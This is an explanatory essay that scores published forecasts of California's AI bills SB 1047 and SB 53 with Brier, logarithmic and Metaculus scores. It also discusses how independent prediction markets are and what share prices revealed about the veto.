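The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. Someone who gave SB 1047 a 50% chance of enactment scores (0.5 − 0)², or 0.25, because the bill was not enacted.

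Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as ln(P), the natural logarithm of the probability P that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For SB 1047, P is the probability of No, so a 23% forecast of enactment scores ln(0.77), or −0.26. Even good forecasts get negative scores, which users found confusing, so Metaculus rescales the result into a Baseline score, equal to 100 × (log₂P + 1). On this scale, a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right outcome scores +100.

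The table applies these rules to forecasts from several sources. None of them is a Metaculus community prediction.

| Chance of enactment | Where the figure comes from | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Newsom's usual veto rate of about 15% | 0.72 | −1.90 | −174 |
| 50% | LessWrong thread, after passage | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 46% | Polymarket, before Newsom's remarks of 17 September | 0.21 | −0.62 | +11 |
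| 40% | LessWrong participant who expected a veto at 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 | +26 |
| 23% | Manifold's mirror market, 20 September | 0.05 | −0.26 | +62 |
| 20% | Polymarket, after the remarks | 0.04 | −0.22 | +68 |

Both rules put the forecasts in the same order, but the logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more. Raising a forecast of enactment from 85% to 99% would have worsened a forecaster's Brier score from 0.72 to 0.98 and their Baseline score from −174 to −564. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because they are more sensitive to differences among probabilities below 10% or above 90%, which matter most for rare events with large consequences. Most of the known forecasts for SB 1047 were far from those extremes.

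The 85% forecast did very badly on SB 1047, but the method behind it works for most bills. A forecaster who gave an 85% chance to every bill that reached Newsom in 2024 would have had an average Brier score of about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. However, people tend to write forecasting questions about bills whose fate is in doubt, while the overall veto rate comes mostly from bills that nobody would ask about.

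Metaculus also calculates a Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. A 20% forecast would have scored +47 if all the other users had said 50%, and 0 if they had all said 20%. Peer scores for the SB 1047 question can't be calculated without the other users' forecasts.

### Why the timing of a forecast matters

Metaculus averages each user's score over the period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and any time before the user's first forecast counts as zero.

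Users with the same forecast on 20 September would have looked equally accurate that day, but their average Baseline scores could have differed widely because the average covers the whole period a question is open. For example, if the SB 1047 question had been open for the 30 days of September, and four users had all forecast 20% from the 17th onwards, one who had been at 20% since the start of the month would have averaged +68. A user who had been at 46% until the 17th would have averaged +38, one who had been at 85% would have averaged −61, and one who had made no forecast until the 17th would have averaged +32.

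Even an exact figure for the community prediction in late September would not be enough to calculate its score either, because the score also depends on what users had forecast in the preceding weeks or months. Metaculus has a separate "spot" score based on the forecast at a single moment, but this is normally when the site first reveals the community prediction to users, which can be long before the outcome.

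If the question opened before the legislature's final votes, early scores would also be a poor measure of how well forecasters understood Newsom. Someone who thought the bill had a 50% chance of passing, and Newsom an 85% chance of signing it if it did, would have forecast about 43% and earned a respectable Brier score of 0.18. After the bill passed, the same person would have forecast 85% and scored 0.72.

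### What a single veto can show

A veto was about five times as likely under an 80% forecast as under a 15% forecast (80 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.3). Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally plausible should have been about 84% confident in the 80% forecast after the veto, up from 50%. This counts against treating SB 1047 as an ordinary bill.

The veto is much weaker evidence about whether 80% was the right probability. A veto was only a third more likely if the right probability was 80% than if it was 60%, so someone who had thought the two equally plausible should have raised their confidence in 80% only from 50% to 57%. The outcome alone can't settle which probability was right, because the forecast that scores best on a single outcome is always 0% or 100%. Here, a forecaster who had been 100% sure of a veto would have had the best score.

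Scores on a single question can reward overconfidence. Suppose a user believed that SB 1047 had a 20% chance of enactment but entered 1%. The user's Baseline score would have been +99 instead of +68. But given the user's beliefs, the expected score was −34 for entering 1% and +28 for entering 20%. Both the Brier and logarithmic scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by entering what they believe, but this advantage is only reliable over many questions.

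In an earlier Metaculus question about a California bill, *Will California Assembly Bill 3155 be chaptered in the 2020 legislative session?* (2020), 34 forecasters gave the bill a 25% chance of becoming law, and that question also resolved No. Two such bills would both fail 56% of the time if each had a 25% chance of becoming law, and 81% of the time if each had a 10% chance, so the two results hardly help to tell which chance is closer to the truth. Even with 100 questions at 25%, the number resolving Yes would typically differ from 25 by about four, so it would be hard to tell whether 20% or 25% was the better forecast.

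Prices on Polymarket and Manifold were close in the days after Newsom's remarks, but that agreement is less reassuring if traders on both sites relied on the same evidence. If two people start at even odds and each finds separate evidence that lowers the chance of enactment to 25%, someone who knew all of it should go down to 10%, because the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3 and then to 1:9. If both people relied on the same evidence, the estimate should stay at 25%.

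The platforms' forecasts were far from independent. Their users read the same news and could see one another's prices. On Manifold, the page for *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* listed the prices of three of the other markets, including the mirror of the Metaculus question. Anyone who saw a gap between two markets could profit by trading until it closed. Metaculus users can copy too, and the site hides the community prediction at the start of many tournament questions to stop people from getting decent scores that way. The agreement between platforms shows that traders kept prices fairly consistent, but it is only weak evidence that 25% was correct.

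### Using the forecast to interpret share prices

Opponents had said the bill would seriously damage the AI industry. If investors agreed, the veto should have raised the share prices of companies like Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft. One trader on the main Manifold market wondered that evening whether Nvidia's shares would rise noticeably.

Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, when stock markets were closed. Mowshowitz reported no major price movement when they opened on Monday, and concluded that the bill could not have mattered much to the industry as a whole. He put most weight on Nvidia's share price, because a large slowdown in AI would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, while Google and Microsoft might conceivably have gained from some kinds of regulation.

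Investors may already have expected a veto. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) allows for this by dividing the change in the share price by the change in the event's probability. If the bill had a 25% chance of becoming law before the veto, the veto should have moved prices by only a quarter of the bill's full effect. If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 2%, for example, its shares should have risen by about 0.5% on Monday, which would be easy to miss.

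Mowshowitz gave two answers to the objection that investors had already priced in the veto. The first was that prediction markets still gave the bill a real chance, so the veto should still have had some visible effect on share prices. The second, which is better, was that share prices had not moved much on 17 September either, when Polymarket's odds of enactment fell from 46% to 20%. Traders came to expect the veto that day, so if investors had priced it in, they should have done much of it then. That fall and the veto together took the chance of enactment from 46% to zero, so share prices should have shown nearly half of the bill's full effect over the two days.

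This is good evidence against a very large effect. If SB 1047 would have cut Nvidia's value by 20%, the shares should have gained about 5% on 17 September and 4% after the veto, and Mowshowitz would have noticed. But a 2% effect would have meant gains of about half a percent on each day, which ordinary trading could easily hide. Dividing by a small change in probability also magnifies the noise, so a 1% move for unrelated reasons on the day after the veto would look like a 4% effect of the bill.

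Plenty of unrelated news came out that Monday. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both rose 0.4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street sets more records to close a winning September* (2024). Mowshowitz himself mentioned possible damage to Spruce Pine's supplies of quartz for chipmaking. RiskReversal Recap (2024), a markets newsletter, listed a Bloomberg story that China was urging local companies to avoid Nvidia's chips. That news could have hidden a gain from the veto.

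Snowberg and colleagues show that a conventional study of the 2006 congressional elections could have found that the Democrats' capture of the House either lowered or raised the S&P 500 by more than 2%, depending on whether the period studied included Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's resignation. When they compared share prices with prediction market prices throughout election night, they found no significant effect.

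Someone could do the same for SB 1047 by comparing Polymarket's price with Nvidia's share price over short intervals on 17 September. If Nvidia's share price did not move in the minutes when the odds were falling, Mowshowitz's argument would be much stronger. The comparison would still provide little evidence about losses to start-ups, academics and open-source developers, because those losses might not show up in large companies' share prices.

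### The forecasts for SB 53

Newsom's decision on SB 53 a year later is a second case, but only a few forecasts of it are available. Metaculus does not appear to have run a question on the bill.

In early September 2025, before the legislature passed SB 53, Ball told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident that it would become law by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on September 29, which gives Ball a Brier score of 0.06 and a Baseline score of +58.

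Ball had to be right about when Newsom would sign as well as whether he would, since Newsom had until mid-October to decide. LAist had noted the year before that Newsom sometimes leaves contentious bills until just before the deadline. If Newsom had signed SB 53 on 2 October, Ball's Brier score would have been 0.56, even though he would have been right that Newsom would sign. Ball must also have thought Newsom was more than 75% likely to sign the bill eventually, unless he saw no chance of a signature in October.

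Traders on Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* were much less sure. The probability was 51% when the market had 10 traders, 47% when it had 12 and 52% when it had 13. These readings are undated, but the first two probably come from the first half of the year. The market resolved Yes on 4 October, so the readings have Brier scores between 0.23 and 0.28, close to the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

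Comparing those prices with Ball's forecast is not quite fair to the traders, because Ball made his after the Senate had passed SB 53 and legislators had weakened it, while some of the Manifold prices came from months earlier. The Manifold market also covered any new California law focused mainly on AI safety, which should have made Yes somewhat more likely than if it had covered only SB 53. Only 17 people had traded on it by the time it resolved, compared with 519 on Polymarket's SB 1047 market, so a price near 50% may mean only that hardly anyone had thought about the question.

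A forecaster who relied on Newsom's overall veto rate and gave each bill an 85% chance of being signed once it reached him would have scored 0.72 on SB 1047 and 0.02 on SB 53. The average, 0.37, is worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% both times, but two bills are far too few to reject the method. They are also too few to establish that Ball is good at predicting Newsom. His 75% forecast for SB 53 is better evidence of his skill than his remark that the 2024 veto had been obvious, because he made the forecast before he knew the outcome.
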